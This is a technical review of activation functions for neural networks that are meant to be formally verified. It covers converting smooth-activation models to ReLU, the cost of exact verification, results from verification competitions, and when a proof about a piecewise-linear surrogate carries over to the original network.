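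Another method keeps ReLU's output but uses a smooth function's slope to compute gradients. It reduced MaxViT-Tiny's accuracy from 69.6% to 51.5%. Flat gradients seem to explain much of the loss in some small networks, but the available fixes aren't reliable.

Hard-tanh is flat on both sides, which makes the problem worse, but its slope is 1 everywhere between its corners. The slope of tanh is only 0.49 at z = 0.9. Across ten layers with pre-activations of 0.9, the slopes of tanh multiply to about 0.0008, and those of hard-tanh to 1. A hard-tanh network can thus learn quickly while its neurons stay in the linear range, but a neuron that leaves this range on every input stops learning.

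### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. Gated versions, such as the LSTM and the GRU, use sigmoid gates to control how much of the state to keep. Hard-sigmoid and hard-tanh are potentially most useful in these networks, but the relevant experiments are few and old.

Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues (2016), in *Noisy Activation Functions*, replaced the smooth functions in existing systems with hard versions and left the other settings unchanged. To counter the zero gradients in the flat regions of the hard functions, they added noise that grew as a pre-activation moved further into those regions. They report that the resulting networks beat their smooth counterparts on a wide variety of tasks. Because the networks had both hard functions and added noise, the gain could come from the noise and not from the hard functions.

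Their units are also not always piecewise-linear after training. At test time, each unit replaces the noise with its average. If this average is zero, the unit becomes a weighted sum of the hard function and its tangent line, which a verifier can handle. One of their main variants uses noise with a non-zero average, which leaves a smooth term in the deployed unit.

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained a gated recurrent network to multiply binary numbers on inputs of length up to 41 and tested it on inputs of length 401. With hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and a penalty on saturated neurons, it reached 99% accuracy after about 800 training steps. With ordinary tanh and sigmoid, it fitted the training data easily but did poorly on the long inputs.

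The hard functions without the penalty also did poorly, because training became unstable. For a pre-activation z, the penalty is in effect

max(0, |z| − 0.9)

which pushes neurons back before they reach the flat pieces. (The paper prints min instead of max, apparently by mistake, since min would never penalise a saturated neuron.)

Leakage is a plausible reason for the difference on long inputs. A sigmoid gate with z = 4 keeps 98.2% of the state at each step, so 0.07% remains after 401 steps, whereas a hard gate past its corner keeps exactly 100%. This advantage may be specific to algorithmic tasks, where the network has to store exact symbols over many steps, and may not carry over to speech or text.

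Freivalds and Liepins rule out leaky functions for the gates because gate values must stay between 0 and 1, but a later result suggests that this is not a strict requirement. Eger, Youssef and Gurevych (2019), in *Is it Time to Swish?*, replaced the sigmoid and tanh in LSTM cells with "penalized tanh", which equals tanh for positive z and a quarter of tanh for negative z. Its values can fall to −0.25, yet it improved results on one difficult language task by two percentage points. They tested 21 activations, but not hard-tanh or hard-sigmoid.

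Even a gated network with only hard functions is not piecewise-linear. A GRU computes its new state as

u·s + (1 − u)·c

where u is the gate, s the old state and c a proposed new value. All three depend on the input, so the products are quadratic wherever the gate is partly open. Someone who needs exact verification would have to use a recurrent network without gates or approximate the products as well.

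### Small networks for control and regression

Small fully connected networks are the easiest to verify, but their accuracy results vary most. The plain MLP on CIFAR-10 lost 4.5 points with ReLU, whereas Eger and colleagues found ReLU to be the best of 21 activations for sentence classification. They trained MLPs with one to four hidden layers on fixed numerical representations of sentences and tried the same 200 random hyperparameter settings for each activation. After tuning, the best and worst activations differed by only about two points.

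The worst activation was the identity function, which turns the network into a linear classifier. Most of these tasks therefore barely needed a nonlinearity, so they provide little evidence about the choice between nonlinear functions. The choice of activation mattered more without tuning. Averaged over all 200 settings, the gap between the best and worst activations exceeded 30 points.

Where tanh is the default, switching to ReLU may not reduce accuracy. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the rule of thumb that ReLU works better than tanh, and tanh better than sigmoid. None of the experiments described here trained policy networks, which choose a controller's actions, so they don't show whether the rule holds for them.

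Piecewise-linear networks are a natural choice for some controllers. Linear model predictive control, for example, repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to choose the next action. With linear dynamics, linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the best action is a piecewise-linear function of the system's state, so a suitable network can represent it without error. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, reports that hard-tanh networks usually need fewer layers and neurons than ReLU networks to represent such controllers, but this doesn't show that they train better.

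Regression on a smooth target is less favourable if the required error is very small. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to compute x² on the interval from −1 to 1 with an error of at most 0.0001. On a piece of width h, the best straight line misses x² by h²/8, so the network needs at least 71 pieces, and therefore at least 70 ReLU neurons. Two GELU neurons are enough. Writing G for GELU, the function

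(G(ax) + G(−ax)) / (a²·√(2/π))

is within 0.00007 of x² when a = 0.02.

This construction overstates GELU's practical advantage. It needs output weights of about 3,100, which training may never reach, and a deeper ReLU network can do the same with fewer neurons.

### Tasks that use the network's derivatives

Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which exists almost everywhere for a ReLU network. Some applications also use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. For example, a physics network may represent a system's energy as a function of position, and the force is minus the derivative of the energy.

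A piecewise-linear network can predict energy accurately but force, the negative derivative of energy, much less accurately. For example, approximating the energy x²/2 by chords of width 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.00125 in the energy but up to 0.05 in the force. Making the pieces ten times narrower reduces the energy error by a factor of 100 but the force error by a factor of only ten. The force also jumps at every breakpoint, which can disturb a simulation that uses it.

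Second derivatives are worse. Suppose someone trains a network u(x) to solve the equation u″(x) = −sin(x) by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. For a ReLU network, u″ is zero everywhere except at the breakpoints, where it does not exist. The loss is then sin²(x) whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the equation. A common approximation avoids this by replacing the second derivative with

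(u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)) / h²

for a small fixed step h. A piecewise-linear network can learn from this expression, but it then satisfies the equation only at the scale of h.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier robust by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The attack that alters them typically follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, this gradient can change abruptly when a neuron's input crosses zero, so it can be a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

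Suppose a neuron's input z is −0.01 during adversarial training. ReLU has slope zero there, so the attack gets no gradient through the neuron, even though raising z by 0.1 would activate it. GELU has a slope of 0.49 at the same point. With ReLU, the training attacks may therefore miss harmful inputs, and the network then isn't trained to resist them. Researchers have reported that smooth activations make adversarially trained image classifiers more robust, and they call the approach smooth adversarial training.

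This is an argument against ReLU when the aim is to resist known attacks. For proving robustness, the useful measure is the share of inputs on which a verifier can complete a proof within a time limit. A smooth network could resist more attacks than a ReLU network and still score lower on this measure, because its proofs are harder to complete.

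## Can a network already trained with smooth activations be converted to ReLU?

A network trained with smooth activations can usually be converted to ReLU. After further training that was short compared with the original training, converted image classifiers and language models have had average scores within about two percentage points of their original scores. The network is first trained with GELU or SiLU, which pass gradients to neurons with negative pre-activations, and then runs with ReLU.

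Nearly everyone who has tried converting a trained network from smooth activations to ReLU wanted speed, because when a ReLU outputs zero, a program can skip the weights that would have multiplied it. This aim affected what researchers changed and measured, so their results cover only part of what matters for verification.

### The procedure

Engineers replace the network's smooth activations with ReLU and keep its weights. They measure how much worse it performs, continue training it on the original data or similar data, and measure again. For language models, this process is called "ReLUfication". The further training changes the weights, so verification has to come after it.

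Switching a network to ReLU without further training can raise its loss sharply, even when each neuron's output changes only slightly. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters that applied ReLU to positive pre-activations and chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative ones. Its validation loss was 1.999 with this mixture but 2.889 with ReLU alone. The second test removed only SiLU's negative outputs, which never go below −0.278. A model that switched to ReLU for the last 5% of its training reached 2.002 with ReLU alone, so a short adjustment avoided almost all of the increase.

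The switch needed no special care. Lomeli and colleagues kept the optimiser's internal state and did not raise the learning rate, which had by then fallen to about a sixtieth of its peak. A longer ReLU phase did not help. In a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.144 when the last 5% of training used ReLU and 2.155 when the last 20% did.

### Why recovery is quick

GELU and ReLU differ noticeably only for inputs near zero, and pre-activations in trained networks tend to be mostly negative. Replacing GELU with ReLU therefore changes the output of many neurons only from a number close to zero to zero.

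The distribution of pre-activations also changes little during conversion. In three GELU networks that Shvetsov and colleagues converted, between 58% and 71% of pre-activations were negative before the conversion and between 58% and 74% afterwards. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the distribution hardly changed when they converted two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Further training seems to adjust the existing network without reorganising it.

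However, replacing GELU with ReLU can change the output even when the pre-activation is negative, and the gap between the two functions is largest at z = −0.75. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that conversion barely changes the weights, but they infer this from the share of negative pre-activations, which doesn't measure how far below zero they are. The argument is also weaker for SiLU, which approaches zero more slowly than GELU as z decreases.

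Another reason for quick recovery is that much of the error is the same for every input. ReLU is never below GELU, so the swap can only raise a neuron's output. Let eᵢ be the amount by which it raises the output of neuron i, and let mᵢ be the average of eᵢ over the data. A neuron in the next layer with weights wᵢ then receives the extra input

Σ wᵢeᵢ = Σ wᵢmᵢ + Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − mᵢ)

The first sum on the right is a constant, so training can cancel it by changing one bias. Only the second sum varies with the input. If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, eᵢ has a mean of 0.117 and a standard deviation of 0.049, so the constant part is larger. Layers without biases have to make the correction through their weights or a normalisation layer.

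This second argument doesn't directly apply to gated units, which compute SiLU(a)·b. The error is multiplied by b, which can be positive or negative, so the errors need not all have the same sign.

Conversion also makes dead neurons less of a problem, because a neuron that is dead after the swap does little harm if its GELU output was already close to zero.

### Image classifiers and BERT

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced GELU with ReLU in BERT-Large, a language model that people fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences. They wanted to divide its layers into groups of neurons and run only the groups each input needs, which works best if most neurons output exactly zero. They continued pre-training the converted model with the original settings and data, which were Wikipedia and a collection of books. After 400 steps, its pre-training loss was close to that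 of the original model, which had taken about 10,000 steps to pre-train.

Shvetsov and colleagues converted three image classifiers with one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data). The table gives both sets of results and those of Mirzadeh and colleagues for two larger language models.

| Network and test | Further training | Smooth | ReLU | Piecewise-linear throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
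| BERT-Large, sentiment (SST-2) | 400 steps | 93.5% | 93.1% | no |
| BERT-Large, inference (MNLI) | 400 steps | 85.2% | 84.8% | no |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 1 epoch | 51.49% | 51.55% | yes |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 epoch | 94.03% | 93.05% | yes |
| MaxViT-Tiny, ImageNet-1K | 1 epoch | 70.30% | 70.15% | no |
| Falcon 7B, average of nine tasks | 30 billion tokens | 66.8% | 65.2% | no |
| Llama 7B, average of nine tasks | 30 billion tokens | 68.4% | 67.1% | no |

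Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so BERT-Large's drop of 0.4 points is three or four sentences. The ResNet lost about one point, the most of any image classifier. Converting it to noisy ReLU was worse, leaving it at 92.31%.

Only the MLP and the ResNet, both small image classifiers, become piecewise-linear throughout, so their results are the most directly relevant to exact verification. Replacing the activations in the other networks is only the first step towards verifying them exactly, because they still contain softmax attention.

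Shvetsov and colleagues recommend conversion over training with ReLU from the start. Conversion did better for their MLP (51.55%, against 46.6% with ReLU throughout) and MaxViT-Tiny (70.15%, against 69.6%), but their ResNet did better with ReLU from the start, at 93.8%.

The converted networks also trained for an extra epoch, which is 20% more training for the MLP, originally trained for only five epochs. Shvetsov and colleagues don't report results for a GELU network given the same extra epoch, so we can't tell how much of the MLP's result comes from the additional training.

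### Large language models

Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and the SiLU inside Llama 7B's gated units. The 30 billion tokens of further training were about 3% of what Llama had originally seen. Falcon's average fell by 1.6 points and Llama's by 1.3. (The score printed for the original Llama on one of the nine tasks, HellaSwag, doesn't fit the printed average. A score of about 56%, instead of the printed 69.9%, would fit, and it would also be in line with the converted model's 55.2%.)

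They suggest that part of the gap may come from the fine-tuning and not from ReLU, and one of their experiments supports this. They fine-tuned Llama with each activation and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 35.1% with SiLU, 35.9% with GELU and just under 35% with ReLU. The same test on Falcon is uninformative because all its scores were between 26% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

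Scores on some individual tasks changed more than the averages did. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stayed the same.

*ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaMA2-7B with ReluLLaMA-7B, a publicly available ReLU version of it. The ReLU version's average score across the benchmarks was only slightly lower, at 37.62% compared with 37.96%. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 12.96% to 5.84%, and its MMLU score fell from 44.45% to 38.64%. The average changed little because the reading comprehension score rose by almost nine points.

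Song, Han and colleagues then tried to make LLaMA2 output more zeros without losing accuracy. After swapping SiLU for ReLU, they added a penalty to the training loss,

λ · (the sum of the absolute values of the gated units' outputs)

and raised λ gradually. Their 7B model reached an average of 38.31%, slightly above the original, with 88% of these outputs equal to zero. The gradual increase mattered. A model trained on the same number of tokens with a constant λ, and tested after the final step described below, averaged 36.34%, against 38.46% for the gradual version. The method also needed about 89 billion tokens, because with 35 billion it still did worse than simpler conversions.

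The final step replaces ReLU with a function that outputs z if z is at least a threshold t > 0, and zero otherwise. This function jumps from 0 to t at the threshold, so a sum of ReLUs cannot represent it exactly. Someone who wants to verify the network can skip this step, since it raised the 7B model's average by only 0.15 points.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, made a bigger change. They replaced SiLU(a)·b with

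ReLU(a)·ReLU(b)

This is not a close replacement, because it discards b wherever b is negative, however large its magnitude. Mistral-7B was converted with 150 billion tokens of further training, then fine-tuned on instructions and mathematical word problems. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 61.57% to 63.65%.

Most of that rise comes from GSM8K, which rose from 40.17% to 50.84%. The average of the other five benchmarks rose only from 66.1% to 66.2%. The *ProSparse* models also trained on instruction data. Both results show that new training data can make up for the performance lost in conversion, but they don't show that ReLU improves a model.

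Some of these changes make the network faster but don't make verification easier. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues then inserted extra ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which let the program skip more computation but would give a verifier more cases to check without removing any smooth function. The converted gated units also still multiply two signals, so they are not piecewise-linear.

### Switching before training ends

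The switch to ReLU can also be planned as part of the original training. Lomeli and colleagues tried this with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Models trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% to 20% of steps did not beat a model that had used ReLU throughout. The switch worked better when the earlier training had exposed the network to ReLU at random.

The table shows the version with the lowest validation loss. During most of its training, each negative pre-activation had a 30% chance of going through SiLU and otherwise went through ReLU, while positive ones always went through SiLU. For the last 5% of training, the whole network used ReLU.

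| Training | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B | Average score, 1.5B | Average score, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 | 44.1% | 48.6% |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 45.1% | 50.9% |

The planned switch closed about three fifths of the gap in loss between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and three quarters of it in the larger one. Lomeli and colleagues describe the resulting models as slightly better than SiLU or on par with it, but both averages are slightly lower than SiLU's.

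Their finding about the plain switch is compatible with the quick recoveries elsewhere because the studies asked different questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues asked whether a converted model comes close to the original, whereas Lomeli and colleagues asked whether it beats a model trained with ReLU from the start, and a converted model can do the first without doing the second. The amounts of further training also differed greatly, since 5% of the smaller model's training was only about 2.4 billion tokens.

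### Accuracy and agreement

Two networks can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. BERT-Large misclassified 6.5% of the SST-2 sentences before conversion and 6.9% afterwards. Each sentence has only two possible labels, so the two versions disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. Given only these error rates, they could disagree on as few as 0.4% of the sentences, if the converted model repeats all the old mistakes, or as many as 13.4%, if it repeats none.

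Such disagreements do not invalidate a proof if the converted network replaces the original, but they matter to people who have tested or relied on the original's behaviour. If the converted network is only a surrogate, a single disagreement inside the input region can make the proof's conclusion false for the original.

Distillation aims at agreement directly. Instead of training the converted network g on the correct answers, engineers train it to reproduce the outputs of the original network f, for example by minimising the average of

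‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

over a large set of inputs x. This needs no labels, so any realistic inputs will do.

Engineers can also fit the ReLU network to the original one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes W₂·GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If they replace GELU with ReLU and keep W₁ and b₁ fixed, they can find the W₂ and b₂ that best reproduce the original outputs by linear regression, which has an exact solution. The new b₂ cancels the constant part of the error.

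Distillation minimises the average difference between the two networks' outputs on the inputs that engineers use. The largest difference over a whole input region can be much greater, and testing a finite set of inputs cannot bound it.

### Replacing the activation without retraining

If the replacement is close enough to the original activation, the network can be used without further training. Hardware designers replace activations this way to avoid computing exponentials on a chip. They divide the range of the pre-activation z into intervals and store a slope m and a constant c for each one. The chip then looks up the interval that contains z and computes m·z + c. A verifier can use the same table, since each entry defines a linear piece.

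For example, 19 equal pieces between −3 and 3 approximate GELU with an error of at most 0.01. The middle piece runs from −0.158 to 0.158 and has m = 0.5 and c = 0.0099. At z = 0.1 the table gives 0.0599, and the true value is 0.0540. The table can output 0 below −3 and z above 3, as ReLU does, for a total of 21 pieces.

The difference from a plain ReLU is large once many errors add up. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes inputs from 1,000 GELU neurons, with weights of 0.03 or −0.03. The table's error is at most 0.01 per neuron, so it can change the next neuron's pre-activation by at most 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.3. ReLU's error can reach 0.170, so the change can reach 5.1. The errors are rarely all at their largest and partly cancel, so the typical change is much smaller in both cases. But the calculation shows why a fine table may work immediately where ReLU needs retraining.

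Because the weights stay the same, a table also preserves the original network's behaviour in a way that retraining does not. The error at every neuron has a known bound, even on untested inputs. However, each neuron now has up to 21 linear pieces, compared with two for a ReLU.

A chip may also round the stored slopes and constants, which leaves small jumps in the activation where neighbouring pieces should meet. If the network runs on such a chip, the verifier needs the rounded table.

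## How hard is exact verification once the network is piecewise-linear?

An exact verifier can always finish on a piecewise-linear network, but it may take a very long time. Each unstable neuron multiplies the number of possible cases by its number of pieces. The table shows the resulting number of cases for 20 unstable neurons. The 19-piece function approximates tanh to within 0.01 between −3 and 3.

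| Activation | Possible cases | Time at a million cases per second | Cases that can occur with two inputs and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2²⁰, about 1 million | 1 second | 211 |
| Hard-tanh | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | 1 hour | 801 |
| 19 pieces | 19²⁰, about 4 × 10²⁵ | 1 trillion years | 61,921 |

### Why solvers check far fewer cases

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because no input can produce most of the combinations. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Twenty lines cross at most 190 times, so they divide the plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, each corresponding to one case. The other activations have several breakpoints, so each neuron gives a set of parallel lines.

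*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) used this geometry to maximise the output of networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, which nominally have 2³², or 4.3 billion, cases. The output is linear on each region, so its maximum over a box is reached at a point where three planes meet, counting the six faces of the box as planes. That leaves 8,436 triples of planes to check. The advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows, and with 20 or more inputs, 20 ReLUs can produce all 2²⁰ cases.

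Bounds on the pre-activations can reduce the number of cases to check, however many inputs the network has. If a hard-tanh neuron's pre-activation stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the neuron is stable because it never leaves the middle piece. A ReLU with the same range is unstable. A hard-tanh network can therefore have fewer cases to check than a ReLU network, even though each neuron has more pieces.

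Branch-and-bound also settles many cases at once. If a solver fixes five of the 20 ReLUs and the resulting bound proves the property, that bound covers all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of active and inactive states for the other 15.

For the same reason, a solver can split the 19 pieces of a finely approximated tanh into two groups and stop if the bounds are good enough, without examining every piece. But when the margin is small, it may have to narrow a neuron down to a single piece, which can take five two-way splits instead of the one that a ReLU needs. The extra pieces also make every subproblem larger, since 20 such neurons become 380 when written as ReLUs.

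### Which functions do the tools accept?

ReLU is the safest choice, because some tools, such as Bright and nnenum, are built for ReLU networks. PyRAT accepts ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others, but its developers claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). So a tool may be unable to guarantee an exact answer for an activation it accepts.

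Some tools handle other piecewise-linear functions too. The 2026 competition included one benchmark (a set of related queries) with leaky ReLU and max pooling, and another with max pooling and clipping, the operation that hard-tanh performs. Judging by the scores that Ladner and colleagues report, both α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, vibecheck, settled at least one query in each benchmark.

If a tool accepts only ReLU, engineers can rewrite other functions exactly, as they can hard-tanh:

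- Leaky ReLU with slope γ is ReLU(z) − γ·ReLU(−z).
- The larger of two numbers a and b, as in max pooling, is a + ReLU(b − a).

A unit step has no such formula, because it jumps from 0 to 1.

Rewriting an activation as ReLUs doesn't change the exact answer, but it can make the search longer. For example, if the input z to a hard-tanh neuron ranges from −2 to 2, the tightest straight-line enclosure of hard-tanh as a whole allows outputs between −0.33 and 0.33 at z = 0. Relaxing the two equivalent ReLUs separately allows outputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The solver can prove less with these looser bounds, so it has to split more often.

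### Exact sets beyond ReLU

Antal and colleagues avoid this rewriting by splitting the set of a layer's possible values at each activation's breakpoints. They represent these values as star sets, each consisting of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights satisfy linear inequalities. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors. After a split, the program discards any empty parts. They worked out the rules for leaky ReLU, hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and the unit step, and ran four test cases with a limit of 48 hours per run.

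Two of the test cases use only ReLU. One is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. The exact method took 9.8 hours on average for the first property and 12.4 hours for the second, where it timed out on three networks. The third and fourth properties took 279 and 98 seconds. All four properties apply to the same family of networks, so network size is a poor predictor of solving time.

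The other ReLU test used eight small drone controllers with two properties each. The exact method proved nine of the 16 queries, found three to be false and timed out on four. The completed runs took between 0.1 seconds and 44 minutes. A faster method that merges the sets into one larger set computed that set in at most 66 seconds but proved none of the queries.

The remaining two tests use the new functions. A thermostat controller with 20 hidden neurons and a unit-step output should switch the heater off between 22 and 23 degrees. The exact method showed that it sometimes doesn't and computed the full set of inputs that cause the mistake.

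The last network classifies sonar echoes as rock or metal. It has 60 inputs, 60 hidden ReLUs and an output that passes through a hard-sigmoid and then a unit step. When each input could change by 0.01, the exact method proved two of four examples and refuted the other two, taking between 4 and 206 seconds. With changes of 0.001, it proved all four in under four seconds each.

These tests provide little evidence about networks whose hidden layers use hard-sigmoid or hard-tanh. None of them use hard-tanh or leaky ReLU, and only the sonar network contains a hard-sigmoid. It has just one, which is unnecessary if the step's threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, because a unit step applied directly to the pre-activation, with a suitable threshold, gives the same class.

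### What have the competitions settled?

The largest network that α,β-CROWN demonstrably handled in 2026 is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The main track had 24 benchmarks worth at most 100 points each, so a tool that settled no queries on one of them could score at most 2,300. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344, so it settled at least one query on every benchmark, including one consisting entirely of VGG16 queries. In 2025, it scored 1,566.9 on 16 benchmarks, so by the same argument it settled at least one query on a classifier with 3.6 million parameters.

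Some VGG16 queries change only one pixel of an input with 150,528 values, which may leave most neurons stable, and a tool can settle a query by finding a counterexample instead of a proof. Settling these queries therefore doesn't show that tools can routinely prove properties of networks that large.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the 2026 main track, or 94%. A comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, shows where α,β-CROWN's additional techniques matter.

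| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. It ran without a GPU, which may account for some of the difference.

### Does random noise make verification easier?

If hard queries depend on rare coincidences among the weights, adding a little random noise to every weight would usually make verification fast. Similar reasoning helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though some carefully designed problems make it very slow.

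Soltanalian's technical report shows that noise gives no such guarantee for exact ReLU verification, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently, as most computer scientists believe.

The proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem has m clauses, each of which lists three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. Let u be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause (plus one inactive unit needed for a technical reason) whose largest output is exactly

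(m − u)/3

It is NP-hard to distinguish problems with u = 0 from problems with u of at least m/10. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. So a verifier that determines whether the output can exceed the midpoint, 19m/60, solves the logic problem with a margin of m/60 on either side.

The noise rarely erases the margin, because the margin grows with the network. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, while the margin is about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the problems in the proof, where m is at least 64. A verifier that was fast on noisy versions of every network could therefore solve these logic problems quickly.

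The theorem is about networks designed to be hard to verify. Trained networks may be easier, and noise could still help a particular verifier on a particular network.

### Training for fewer unstable neurons

A more promising approach is to train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Stabilising 10 of 20 unstable ReLUs reduces the possible cases from about a million to 1,024.

A competition benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates the effect in reverse. Its designers take an existing query and make stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes, which makes the property harder to verify. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is simply z. It also equals

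2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which contains two unstable ReLUs. The network's function is the same, but a solver now has more to split.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a training method for reducing instability, known as ReLU stability. During training, a program computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation over the input region. The ReLU is stable if l and u have the same sign, which makes their product positive. Training therefore adds a penalty such as

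−tanh(1 + l·u)

for each neuron. A neuron with bounds −1 and 2 receives a penalty of 0.76, and one with bounds 0.5 and 3.5 receives −0.99, so training favours the second.

The penalty can reduce accuracy, because a ReLU that stays active or stays inactive for every input is just a linear function. The aim is for neurons to switch between input regions but not within one. Engineers who convert a smooth network to ReLU could add the penalty during the fine-tuning that the conversion already requires. They would have to choose the size of the input region in advance, since a neuron that is stable on a small region may be unstable on a larger one.

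Certified training, which trains a network to be provably robust, often uses bounds on the neurons in a similar way, but it doesn't remove the need for search. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query and timed out on 2,994 (5%). The table shows the four networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the region.

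| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network is more accurate but has lower certified accuracy. This may be because it has more than twice as many timeouts, and an image can't count as certified until the verifier finishes its proof.

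### Verifying the smooth network directly

The main alternative to a surrogate is to run branch-and-bound on the smooth network itself. α,β-CROWN does this with GenBaB, the method introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. One difficulty is choosing where to split a neuron's range, because a smooth curve has no obvious split point like a ReLU's at zero. For tanh between 0 and 3, splitting at the midpoint leaves a gap of up to 0.183 between the curve and its chords, while splitting at 1 reduces this to 0.092. GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and looks them up during verification. To choose which neuron to split, it uses linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help.

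The 2026 scores imply that α,β-CROWN settled at least one query on every main-track benchmark with smooth functions. These include a power-grid benchmark with sigmoids, squares and trigonometric functions, and one with small vision transformers that use softmax. The transformer benchmark excludes images that had known counterexamples or that simple bounds could verify, so the queries α,β-CROWN settled there probably required proofs with tighter bounds or splitting.

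It makes sense to try direct verification first, because if it succeeds, the proof already applies to the smooth network and no surrogate is needed. A surrogate is worth considering when direct verification times out. Its advantage is speed, since direct verification would also finish eventually if the margin is positive. Neither competition paired a smooth network with a piecewise-linear surrogate, so their results don't show how large that advantage is.

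## When does a proof about the surrogate hold for the smooth network?

A proof about the surrogate also holds for the smooth network if the proof's margin is larger than the network gap, which is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over the input region. This rule takes one line to prove, but finding a useful bound on the gap is harder, especially for deep networks. The rule covers only properties that are inequalities on the output.

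### The margin rule

Let d(x) be the smooth network's output at x, and d̂(x) the surrogate's. Suppose a verifier has proved that d̂(x) ≥ m for every x in the input region, and that d(x) and d̂(x) differ by at most E there. Then, for every such x,

d(x) ≥ d̂(x) − E ≥ m − E

so the smooth network satisfies the inequality with margin m − E. The toy classifier had a margin of 0.5, so with a gap of 0.3 the smooth network would keep a margin of 0.2.

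E must be a proved upper bound, not just the largest difference that turned up in tests.

The rule depends only on how far the smooth network's output can fall below the surrogate's. If it never falls below, the proof holds for the smooth network without any margin. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses this kind of one-sided approximation to verify a smaller network in place of a large one. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) describes a version in which the property is an upper limit on the output and the simplified network's output is never lower than the original's, so any limit that holds for the simplified network also holds for the original.

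Robustness queries compare two logits. If each of the surrogate's logits can be off by E, class A's logit may be E too high and class B's logit E too low, so A's lead can be off by 2E. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses a rule with this factor of two. If τ bounds the error, a surrogate margin above 2τ certifies that the original network is robust, and a margin of −2τ or less proves that it isn't.

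Bounding A's lead directly usually gives a smaller loss than 2E. Suppose two neurons feed both logits, with weights 0.9 and 0.5 for class A and 0.7 and −0.1 for class B, and each neuron's output can be off by 0.1. Then A's logit can be off by 0.14 and B's by 0.08, a total of 0.22. But A's lead depends on the neurons with weights 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it can be off by only 0.08. This bound is smaller because most of the first neuron's error shifts both logits equally and cancels.

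*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same differences between output weights to bound how far a classifier's margin moves when its weights change. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) makes a similar improvement for changes to the input. For a surrogate, engineers can add a final linear layer that computes A's lead and treat the result as the network's output.

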